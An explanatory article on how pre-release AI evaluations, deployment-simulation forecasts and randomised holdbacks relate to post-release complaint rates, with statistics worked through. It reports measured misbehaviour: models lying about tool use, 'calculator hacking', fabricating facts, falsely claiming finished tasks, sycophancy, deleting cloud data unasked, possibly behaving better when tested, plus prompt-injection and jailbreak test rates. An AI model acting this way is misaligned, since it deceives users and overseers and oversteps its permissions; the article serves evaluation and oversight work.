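# Comparing pre-release AI evaluations with post-release complaints when users and tasks change

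## What a pre-release score and a complaint rate each count

A pre-release evaluation is a test that an AI developer runs on a model before the public can use it. A *complaint rate* is the number of complaints that users make about a released model (thumbs-down clicks, reports, support tickets) divided by the number of conversations they have with it. Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, collect both. The two measures count different events, in different conversations, among different people, so one can improve while the other worsens even if both are correct. A rise in complaints therefore doesn't always mean that the tests missed a problem, though sometimes they did.

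| Source | Numerator | Denominator | Whose use it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test suite | Answers that a grader marks as failures | Prompts in the suite | Whatever the suite's makers wrote or collected |
| Prompts chosen for difficulty | The same | Prompts likely to trip a model | Attackers, and users whom earlier models served badly |
| Expert testers | Problems the testers notice | Usually none | A few specialists, often employees |
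| Small live trial | Thumbs-down clicks, lost side-by-side comparisons | Conversations or comparisons in the trial | A small number of current users |
| Thumbs-down clicks | Clicks | Replies or conversations | Users who bother to rate |
| In-product reports | Written reports | Conversations, if anyone works out a rate | Users who know the feature and want a fix |
| Support tickets | Tickets, including those about bills and outages | Customers or conversations | Mostly paying customers |
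| Public incidents | Posts and news stories | None | People with an audience |

### Before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the four pre-release sources as parts of one review. The company runs test sets in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced employees talk to the model in sessions they call "vibe checks". Safety testers try to provoke harmful answers, a practice known in the industry as red teaming. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving a small number of users the candidate model and looking at their ratings, preferences and usage.

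Most prompts in pre-release tests are deliberately unlike ordinary traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the industry's usual material as a mix of synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts and real ones that testers picked for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Testers use this mix because a random sample of ordinary conversations can miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 will most likely contain no failures.

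The resulting percentage describes the test set, not the product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied that model, reports results on hard conversations from real use, which the company assembled around cases that its existing models handled poorly. The card states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Another of its tests uses ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, so complaints about those models supply the denominator for the new model's error rate. Such a set favors new models, because one that failed just as often as the old model, but on different questions, would do better on a collection of the old model's failures. Similarly, OpenAI says that older models score worse on its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) partly because the attacks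 targeted them.

Denominators vary even within one document. OpenAI grades only the final reply in ordinary safety tests, but every message the model sends in simulated conversations about mental health. In a test of instructions hidden in web pages and other material that the model reads, the unit is a scenario with 15 attempts, and the attacker wins if any attempt succeeds. The attacker won 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are higher than the chance that a single attack works, and both are far from the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong.

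One method, *deployment simulation*, has an unreleased model write the next reply in recent real conversations, and a grader then counts the bad replies. Even this method misses some use. Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they left out business accounts, temporary chats, traffic from other companies' software and every conversation with an attached file.

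A small live trial involves real users, as complaints do, but it has the same weakness as user ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT an update that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. Results on the company's test sets had generally looked good, but none of the tests in the release process tracked sycophancy. The trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. A score can include only the failures that somebody has thought to define, and in this case the users' ratings did not reveal the one that was missing.

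### After release

Complaints come from real conversations, but very few users complain. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sampled 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant and found 65 clicks on the dislike button, or 0.16%. Using simple rules, with a language model checking the matches, the study also found 199 complaints typed into the chat, 4,773 rephrased questions and 10,337 repeated ones. People repeat questions for many reasons, so a repeat is weak evidence of failure, and these counts should not be read as a failure rate. The typed complaints are stronger evidence, and there were about three times as many of them as dislike clicks.

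The choice of denominator matters as much here as it does in testing. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) up or down. Those same ratings fell in about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%). If a new model invites longer conversations, ratings per turn can fall while ratings per conversation stay the same, and a team that switches denominators between launches will find a trend that does not exist. The study also kept only people with more than ten requests, which is a sensible way to remove idle experiments but also removes many of the newcomers who matter most at a launch.

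Written reports, tickets and public posts are more useful for diagnosing faults than for counting failures. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, credits people who used the coding tool's feedback command and those who posted reproducible examples online with making it possible to find three faults. But one fault can bring forty tickets from one large customer and none from another, and a post read by a million people still reports only one failure. Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes the company's explanation that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not sent in as feedback. This makes complaints easier to study than the uneventful conversations engineers would need for comparison.

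### How the complaint rate breaks down

All conversations can be sorted into *groups* (statisticians say strata), each containing conversations with the same user type, task, product or other recorded feature. The *task mix* is the share of conversations devoted to each kind of task. Some groups are defined more by the user's intention than by the task, such as *adversarial probing*, in which the user tries to make a model misbehave.

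For each group $g$, let $w_g$ be its share of traffic. Let $f_g$ be its *failure rate*, the share of its conversations in which the model misbehaves, whether or not anyone reports it. Let $r_g$ be its *reporting probability*, the chance that a failure leads to a complaint. Finally, let $b$ stand for complaints made where nothing failed, again per conversation. Then the complaint rate is

$$C = \sum_g w_g \, f_g \, r_g + b$$

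This equation is an accounting identity, so it holds however users behave, provided that each conversation yields at most one complaint (otherwise $r_g$ is the average number of complaints per failure). It shows how little we can learn from a change in $C$ alone. Suppose an assistant handles everyday questions and coding. Everyday questions make up 80% of its traffic. It fails on 2% of them, and users complain about 5% of those failures. Coding makes up the other 20%. The assistant fails on 10% of coding conversations, and users complain about 10% of those failures. Another 2 complaints per 10,000 conversations come from people whom the assistant served properly.

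| What changes | Complaints per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 8 + 20 + 2 = 30 |
| Coding grows from 20% to 40% of traffic | 6 + 40 + 2 = 48 |
| Coding failures rise from 10% to 19% | 8 + 38 + 2 = 48 |
| Coders report 19% of failures, up from 10% | 8 + 38 + 2 = 48 |
| Complaints without a failure rise from 2 to 20 | 8 + 20 + 20 = 48 |

Only the third row describes a model that got worse, and nothing in the number 48 distinguishes it from the others.

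This difficulty arose in Anthropic's own data. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 14 months of Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down, and found that a growing share could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Over the same period, software development shrank as a share of the rated conversations, while several riskier subjects, such as mental health, grew. The researchers write that they cannot tell apart a real change in behaviour, a change in who uses Claude and a change in who gives feedback, which are the three factors in the sum.

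The reporting probability also depends on how visible a failure is, and it can jump just after a launch, when many people are looking for faults. Some failures please the people they affect. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with more potential for this kind of distortion got higher approval ratings, and OpenAI's sycophantic update did well with its trial users. For failures like these, $r_g$ may be close to zero, so a low complaint rate is poor evidence that they are rare. The term $b$ has the opposite effect. It includes complaints from developers who, as Nam and colleagues note, may be frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand, and from people who object to a proper refusal or to the price.

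In the same notation, a pre-release score is roughly $\sum_g v_g f_g$, where $v_g$ is the group's share of the test prompts. The formula has no reporting probability because a grader looks at every answer, although graders also make errors. Suppose the invented assistant is tested on a suite that is half everyday questions and half coding, with prompts no harder than real ones, and fails 6% of it. In live traffic, the same model fails in 3.6% of conversations and draws complaints in 0.3%. All three figures are correct, and each is an *aggregate rate*, a single overall rate equal to the average of the group rates weighted by each group's share.

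Getting from 6% to 3.6% requires *reweighting*, which means counting some observations more and others less so that a sample matches another population. Reweighting works only if every kind of conversation in the target population also occurs in the sample, a condition called *overlap*, because weights can't make up for missing observations. Uneven weights also reduce precision. Analysts express this loss as the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision as the weighted sample.

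### Changed conversations and changed answers

Leave reporting aside and consider failures alone. The failure rate after a launch can differ from the rate before it because different conversations occur, or because the model answers the same conversation differently. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a formal way to separate the two. Its example is a model that learns from data in West Virginia and then goes to work in Maryland, where the inputs differ and the same input may also lead to a different outcome. Carried over to a launch, let $R_{old}(x)$ and $R_{new}(x)$ be the chances that the old and new models fail on conversation $x$. Let $P$ be the conversations before the launch, $Q$ those after it, and $S$ a set of the kinds that occur in both. Then

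$$E_Q[R_{new}] - E_P[R_{old}] = \big(E_S[R_{old}] - E_P[R_{old}]\big) + \big(E_S[R_{new}] - E_S[R_{old}]\big) + \big(E_Q[R_{new}] - E_S[R_{new}]\big)$$

The middle bracket compares two models on identical conversations, so it measures changed behaviour. Each outer bracket keeps one model and changes the conversations.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply to real conversations from GPT-5.2's time and then to ones from its own time. The model and test set-up were the same in both runs, so any difference in misbehaviour came from the conversations. The effects of the model and the conversations are easiest to separate for a single reply, because in a longer exchange the model's first answer shapes the user's next message. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that a launch can itself change the inputs, when people discover what a new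 model can do and start asking for it.

In practice, analysts work with groups of conversations, not single ones. The *composition effect* is the part of a change in an aggregate rate that comes from changes in the groups' shares, and the *within-group change* is the part that comes from changes in the rates inside groups. The first reflects changed inputs and the second reflects changed behaviour only to the extent that the inputs within each group stay similar. If programmers start to bring harder problems while coding keeps its share of traffic, the extra failures will count as a within-group change even though they come from changed inputs.

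*Simpson's paradox* occurs when a comparison between two populations has one result in every group and the opposite result overall. It can arise when groups with different rates make up different shares of the two populations. For example, an overall failure rate can rise even though the rate in each group fell.

A product's behaviour can change even when its model doesn't. Two of the three faults that Anthropic found in Claude Code came from the product around models already in use. One was a lower default for how long the model reasons, and the other was a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning. The third fault was an instruction to write shorter replies, which shipped alongside a new model but also affected two older ones. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating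 users' reports in early March 2026. At first it had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

Those complaints reflected a real fault that the tests had missed. But a launch that doubled the number of programmers using the model could have produced the same rising line even if the model had no fault. A *holdback*, a randomly chosen set of users who stay on the old model while others receive the new one, would help to tell the two cases apart, but many teams will not have kept one. They need to know whether the old model would have failed less often with the same users and requests.

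## Forecasting before release on recent conversations

Deployment simulation lets a developer find out before launch how a new model would answer existing users, though it cannot replay conversations with users who have not arrived yet. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used conversations from four releases in the company's GPT-5 series to forecast how three of those models would behave in real use. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

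### From an old conversation to a forecast

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message. If the draw picks someone's follow-up question about a tax form, for example, the sample keeps the original question, the old model's answer and the follow-up.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the live product.
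3. Audit the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and freeze it. A grader is a set of instructions with which another language model labels replies.
5. File the predicted rates. The share of simulated replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

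Because the sample is drawn from individual messages, a long conversation is more likely than a short one to appear in it, and the rates are per 100,000 replies. These rates must be converted before they can be compared with complaints per conversation.

Freezing the graders matters because the forecast and the outcome then share many of the same grading mistakes. Even if a grader misses half of all cases, its count before release can still predict its count after release well, although neither count gives the true rate. The grader in this study, GPT-5 Thinking, read the candidate's written reasoning as well as its answer when checking for deceptive behaviour. If a new model's reasoning became harder to read, the grader would miss more cases than before, and the two counts would no longer be comparable.

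Each simulation covers a single reply. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The audit in step 3 has succeeded once. GPT-5.1 was prone to what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, using its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have caught this before release. They ran this test in hindsight on a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence that the audit would catch subtler ones. For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They concluded that no new kind occurs in more than about 3 replies per 100,000, assuming that the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times and that there are at most ten new kinds to find. Failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages can still make the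 news, but OpenAI does not expect the method to measure them.

Tests built from real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise. When GPT-5.2 was asked to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each conventional test suite. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its scores on conventional tests will differ more from its behaviour in real use than its scores on simulated conversations will.

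### The traffic behind the figures

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of its three predecessors. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. All were rare, with GPT-5.4's rates ranging from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

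The figures describe only text chat by consumers. In addition to the exclusions already described, such as business accounts and attachments, the team left out OpenAI employees and everyone using Codex, the company's coding agent. If most complaints after a launch come from programmers or companies, these forecasts don't cover them.

For GPT-5.4, the team checked its forecast against real behaviour from day 7 to day 21 after release. Waiting a week excludes much of the curiosity and fault-finding that a launch can attract, so the results better reflect settled use, but it probably also makes the forecast easier to get right. No one has checked the forecast against the first few days, so a team comparing it with complaints should count complaints from day 7 to day 21 only.

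### Two cheaper forecasts to beat

A simulation on this scale is worth running only if it beats something simpler. Williams and colleagues set it against two rivals.

One was OpenAI's *Challenging Prompts*, the collection of hard conversations from its system cards, which the company also uses for launch decisions. If a new model fails more of these prompts than its predecessor did, the implied forecast is that the same misbehaviour will become more common in use. To get a rate as well as a direction, the team fitted a line for each category to the results of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2,

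$$\log(\text{real rate}) = \alpha \log(\text{failure rate on the hard prompts}) + \beta$$

and then put in GPT-5.4's failure rate. Three points are very few for a line with two free parameters, so a bad estimate may be the fault of the fit and not of the prompts. Only nine of the 20 categories have such prompts.

The other baseline was to assume that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. This takes no extra work and covers all 20 categories.

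For most comparisons, the study measures error as the larger rate divided by the smaller, $\max(r_1/r_2,\; r_2/r_1)$. If the true rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both twofold errors. The formal tests use a different score. If a grader flags $K$ of $N$ real replies and the forecast was $p$, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big(K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big)$$

which measures how surprising the count would be if the forecast were true. Lower is better. A twofold error on a common failure costs far more on this score than a twofold error on a rare one.

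### How the forecasts did

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of change. It can be compared with the Challenging Prompts in 27 cases, covering nine categories over three launches. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the Challenging Prompts 7 times. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were in extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the forecast was always "no change". Both methods missed the rise in sexual content from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

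In the 14 cases where the real rate moved less than that, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, not much better than a coin toss. Nobody knows before release which rates will move a lot, so the results for all 27 cases are a fairer guide to how reliable a new forecast is. Across those cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. By OpenAI's count, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Across 60 pairs of category and launch, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that puts the common ones at the top will correlate strongly with the real rates. In the category figures for GPT-5.4, the simulated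 rates and the old model's rates each have a correlation of roughly 0.87 with the real ones.

A few of the GPT-5.4 categories show the range, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
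| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The rate of calculator hacking also tripled, but the simulation had predicted a steep fall, and the actual rate was 21 times higher than predicted. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three for either behavior.

Overall, the simulation did not beat that assumption. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test found no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66). The score weights common failures heavily, so a few categories decided the result. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, but would have been further behind if lying about tools were excluded instead.

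Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation's rate was closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than GPT-5.2's was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This difference is partly built in, because a forecast of no change will do well where little changed. Still, it suggests that the method could be used to warn of large shifts. A developer who wanted only the most likely rate for a typical category could have used GPT-5.2's rate without running the simulation.

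### What the team registered, and when

To keep the results from influencing its forecasts, the team preregistered them, publicly filing its predictions and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April, without changing the categories, measurement window or tests. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. In its shorter account, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered and does not mention the revision.

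After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. A bug in their code had made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made "no change" look like a poor forecast in the category that mattered most.

| Version of the forecasts | Against "no change" | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
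| Filed before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after the outcomes were known | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

Both corrections made the team's own method look worse, so they are unlikely to reflect wishful thinking. But the only forecasts made before the launch did not convincingly beat either rival. In the final result, the method did better than the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, but the team had already seen the data, so Williams and colleagues do not present this result as confirmation.

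### Changed traffic or a faulty simulation

A forecast can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated product differs from the real one. Only the change in conversations interests someone trying to explain a rise in complaints, because the difference between the products is a defect of the test.

The study separates them by comparing GPT-5.4's two simulated runs with its real use. For any kind of misbehaviour, let $s_{old}$ be the simulated rate on conversations from GPT-5.2's time, $s_{new}$ the simulated rate on conversations from GPT-5.4's own time, and $r$ the rate in the live product. Then

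$$\frac{s_{old}}{r} = \frac{s_{old}}{s_{new}} \times \frac{s_{new}}{r}$$

The left-hand side is the forecast error. The fraction $s_{old}/s_{new}$ isolates the effect of changed traffic, since only the source of the conversations differs. The fraction $s_{new}/r$ compares simulated replies with replies from the live product, using the same model and conversations from the same period, so any gap beyond sampling noise comes from the set-up.

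In an invented example, a failure occurs in 10 of 100,000 simulated replies to old conversations, 20 of 100,000 simulated replies to new ones, and 40 of 100,000 replies in real use. The forecast from old conversations is too low by a factor of four. Changed traffic explains a factor of two, and the simulation set-up explains the other. If the real rate were 10 of 100,000 instead, the forecast would be exact because two effects cancelled out. The change in traffic would still have doubled the rate, but the simulation would have overstated it by a factor of two. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't prove that the traffic stayed the same.

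For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from flaws in the simulation. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, compared with the actual worst of 21-fold. They suspect the main cause was generating replies through different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. Simulating tools is a deeper problem, because web search results change from week to week, and calculator hacking, the category with the worst error, is a misuse of the browser.

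Coding agents depend on tools even more, since a single task can involve hundreds of actions on files and networks. An unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 of its employees' Codex sessions, OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That share rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network connections. It therefore seems that engineers can reduce the set-up error.

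A 2.5-fold difference still matters when traffic changes, though it is small compared with a 21-fold one. If new conversations make a failure 2.5 times as common, complaints about it can rise by the same factor without any change in the model. OpenAI counts even a 1.5-fold change as large.

Changing the source of the conversations changes the assistant's earlier replies as well as the users and their requests, so the 2.5 reflects both. Conversations from GPT-5.4's time usually contain earlier replies by GPT-5.4, while older ones contain replies by GPT-5.2.

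### Drift while the model stays the same

Failure rates also change between launches. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates during the deployments before GPT-5.4, excluding weeks with little data, and compared the variation within each deployment with the change from one deployment to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between deployments. The change between deployments was larger only for the most changeable categories, those above the 75th percentile.

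OpenAI causes part of this drift. During a deployment, it updates the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and makes other adjustments. A "deployment" in this comparison therefore uses the same model throughout, but the product changes, and the analysis can't separate the effects of these updates from the effects of changes among users. Some of the drift is also chance, because the measured rate of a failure that occurs five times in 100,000 replies will vary from week to week even if nothing changes.

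The researchers' lesson for forecasting is to replay the most recent conversations available. They had sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use and smooth out the seasons, but came to think this may have been a mistake. Drift is a bigger problem for comparisons of the weeks before and after a launch. When a typical rate changes as much over an ordinary period while one model is in use as it does between models, a change of that size after a launch is weak evidence that the launch caused it. A holdback avoids this problem because both models run at the same time.

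### Launches that bring new abilities or new people

The 2.5-fold figure comes from one model change, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, in one consumer chat product whose users mostly had access to a recent model already. Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence about launches that abruptly extend what a model can do. They list other events that could make old conversations a poor guide, including new tools, connections to other companies' services, and changes in privacy settings that alter which conversations a developer may replay. The forecasts got worse when the team replayed public chats from 2023 and 2024.

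If a new model can, for the first time, take over a user's inbox and answer the mail, many people will try it. Conversations with the old model contain almost no such requests, because it would have refused them or failed, so people had no reason to make them. Replaying more of the old conversations helps with rare failures in familiar kinds of use, and developers could go further by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. But neither technique produces requests that nobody has made yet.

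The forecast has the same problem when the users change. If a price cut brings in a million students, last month's traffic won't include their conversations, so even a faithful simulation will miss them. The forecast still usefully describes how the new model would treat existing users, but it doesn't predict the rate the company will see after release, let alone the complaints.

### Forecasts in later system cards

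OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts of this kind, but there is little evidence so far of how accurate they were. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) contains estimates made by replaying GPT-5.4 conversations. OpenAI called the method experimental and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased, because even GPT-5.4's own rates differed between the simulation and real use. The estimates also covered the model without its surrounding safeguards, so OpenAI expected lower rates in the actual product.

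By July OpenAI was more confident. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, would produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% more forbidden sexual content and roughly 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. It also predicts about 30% fewer false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI simulated both models so that any set-up flaw affecting both equally would cancel out. But it used a lenient statistical test, in which one in ten unchanged categories would appear to change by chance, and did not correct for testing many categories.

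The card gives median simulation errors of 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI obtained these figures by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, so they cover only errors from the simulation set-up and leave out any effect of changed traffic.

OpenAI writes that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. For harassment, the April forecast for GPT-5.5 was 56 per 100,000 replies and the July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6, yet the July comparison found no significant difference between the two models in that category. Most of the gap must therefore come from changes in the measurement or the traffic. Freezing the graders is of little use unless the rest of the measurement setup also stays fixed until the forecast has been checked.

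The closest to a confirmed forecast since GPT-5.4 comes from OpenAI, which replayed its employees' coding sessions and predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored employees' real use. This is encouraging, but the company gives no figures for the match, and some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, an advantage that a forecast for a public launch would lack.

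In September, OpenAI reported a simulation for GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The contents of OpenAI's system card for Astra include that forecast but none for ChatGPT traffic. Two OpenAI documents from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list the Challenging Prompts but no simulated forecast in their chapters on forbidden content. Outsiders who want to compare complaints about forbidden content from these models with a pre-release figure must therefore rely mostly on results from hard prompts.

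## Keeping a randomly assigned comparison group during rollout

A holdback lets a developer compare complaints and failures among users kept on the old model with those among everyone else over the same days. Experimenters call the two groups *arms*. Website operators have long tested new pages this way, and most published evidence about what goes wrong comes from their tests.

### Why a random draw beats a calendar

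A before-and-after comparison includes the effects of everything that changed between the two periods. On 20 April 2026, Anthropic withdrew an instruction for shorter replies that had made Claude Code's work worse, and on 23 April it reset every subscriber's usage limits. If complaints fell that week, the cause could have been better code or the extra usage. If Anthropic had first withdrawn the instruction for a random half of its users, the reset would have reached both halves, and the difference in complaints between them would still have measured the effect of withdrawing the instruction.

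A random draw takes no account of whether someone is a programmer, a newcomer or a habitual complainer. With enough users, each arm therefore gets nearly the same share of each, including kinds of user that nobody thought to record. In the notation for complaint rates, the group shares $w_g$ match, and the difference between the arms becomes

$$C_{new} - C_{old} \approx \sum_g w_g\,(f'_g r'_g - f_g r_g) + (b' - b)$$

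where the primes mark the new model's arm. The difference in population has gone, but the reporting probabilities are still there. People who know they have a new model may look harder for faults, or forgive more of them. A holdback therefore measures how the switch changed complaints. To measure how it changed failures, the developer has to run the same graders on random samples of replies from both arms.

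The two arms have matching shares of each kind of user and task only at assignment. If the new model is better at coding, its users may bring it more code, and the arms' task mixes will then differ. That difference is an effect of the new model, so the overall comparison should include it. But a comparison of programmers across the two arms should identify them by what they did before assignment.

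### Setting up the arms

The developer should assign each user, rather than each conversation, to a model. Someone who uses both models may complain about one because of what the other did. Assigning by account is also safer than assigning by browser. Coey (2016) explains in *Imperfect Treatment Assignments* that most websites recognise visitors by cookies, small files stored in the browser, and assign those cookies to groups. A person with a phone and a laptop can then end up in both groups, which makes the models look more alike than they are. An assistant that people can use without logging in has the same problem.

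Both arms need the same feedback button, in the same place, and the same graders. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker, who ran web experiments at Microsoft, describe experiments that gave wrong results because the two arms tracked clicks differently. If a new model arrives with a redesigned screen that makes the button easier to find, complaints will rise regardless of how good the model is.

Two checks catch many errors in assigning users and recording their data. The first is an A/A test, which gives both arms the same model and should find no difference beyond chance. *A dirty dozen* (Dmitriev et al., 2017) recommends the second, which is to count the users in each arm before looking at any result. If a planned even split yields 500,000 users in one arm and 495,000 in the other, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million trials. Something is removing users from one arm,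 perhaps a crash that stops their data from arriving, and the missing users may be those with the most to complain about.

Complaints are rare, so the arms must be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of conversations in each arm is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where $p$ is the average complaint rate and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 48 complaints per 10,000 conversations from 30 takes about 19,000 conversations in each arm, but telling 33 from 30 takes about 560,000. Real tests need more than this, because the formula treats conversations as independent and one annoyed person may complain ten times.

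### Counting people where chance put them

Some users will use a different model from the one they were assigned. The standard response, which medical statisticians call *intention-to-treat analysis*, is to count all users in the arm they were assigned to, whichever model they used. This means counting some conversations with the old model towards the new model's arm, but grouping users by the model they used would be worse.

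Suppose two models are equally good. Programmers hold 20% of conversations and make 100 complaints per 10,000 conversations, while everyone else makes 10. Two equal-sized, randomly assigned arms would then both have a rate of 28. If half the programmers in the new model's arm switch back to the old model out of habit, comparing complaints by assigned model still gives 28 for both. Comparing them by the model people used gives 20 for the new model and about 35 for the old one, because some of the users most likely to complain are now counted under the old model.

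Counting complaints by assignment dilutes the measured effect. If the new model doubled everyone's complaints, the difference between the groups would be 46 against 28 per 10,000, compared with 56 against 28 if nobody could switch back. Analysts can partly correct for this by dividing the difference by the share of conversations that the assignment changed. Here that is 18 divided by 0.9, or 20 extra complaints per 10,000, which is the right figure for those who stayed with the new model. It is below the 28 extra complaints for all users because the programmers who left were among those the new model would have served worst. The division also assumes that briefly using the new model had no effect on those who went back.

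### When the split changes during the rollout

Developers usually give a new model to a small share of users first, in case it has a serious fault, and then raise the share, a practice called ramp-up. Crook, Frasca and colleagues warn in *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (2009) that ramp-up can easily lead a team to choose the worse version. In their example, a website with a million visitors a day tries a new version on 1% of them on Friday and on 50% on Saturday. The measure is the conversion rate, the share of visitors who take a desired action, such as buying something.

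| | Friday (99% old, 1% new) | Saturday (50% each) | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20,000 of 990,000 = 2.02% | 5,000 of 500,000 = 1.00% | 25,000 of 1,490,000 = 1.68% |
| New version | 230 of 10,000 = 2.30% | 6,000 of 500,000 = 1.20% | 6,230 of 510,000 = 1.22% |

The new version has a higher conversion rate on each day but a lower one overall. Visitors converted about twice as often on Friday as on Saturday, whichever version they saw. The old version got two-thirds of its visitors on Friday, while the new version got only 2% then and the rest on Saturday, so the overall rates mostly compare Friday with Saturday. Lathia (2017) describes a real experiment in which the new version looked worse because most of its users came on the last two days.

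The same arithmetic can make a bad model look good on complaints. If complaints about both models are high during the excitement after an announcement and then fall, a growing arm will have most of its conversations after the fall, which lowers its overall complaint rate.

Keeping the split constant avoids the problem. If the split has to change, the analyst can compute each arm's rate separately for every period with a constant split, then average the periods with the same weights in both arms:

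$$\hat{C}_a = \sum_e \frac{n_e}{n}\, C_{a,e}$$

Here $C_{a,e}$ is the rate for arm $a$ in period $e$, and $n_e/n$ is the share of all users, across both arms, who entered the test in that period. Friday and Saturday each count for half in the example, so the new version has the higher rate, 1.75% against 1.51%. But half the weight goes to a Friday figure based on only 10,000 visitors. Saturday alone gives a lead of 0.20 percentage points instead of 0.24, with less than a third of the uncertainty.

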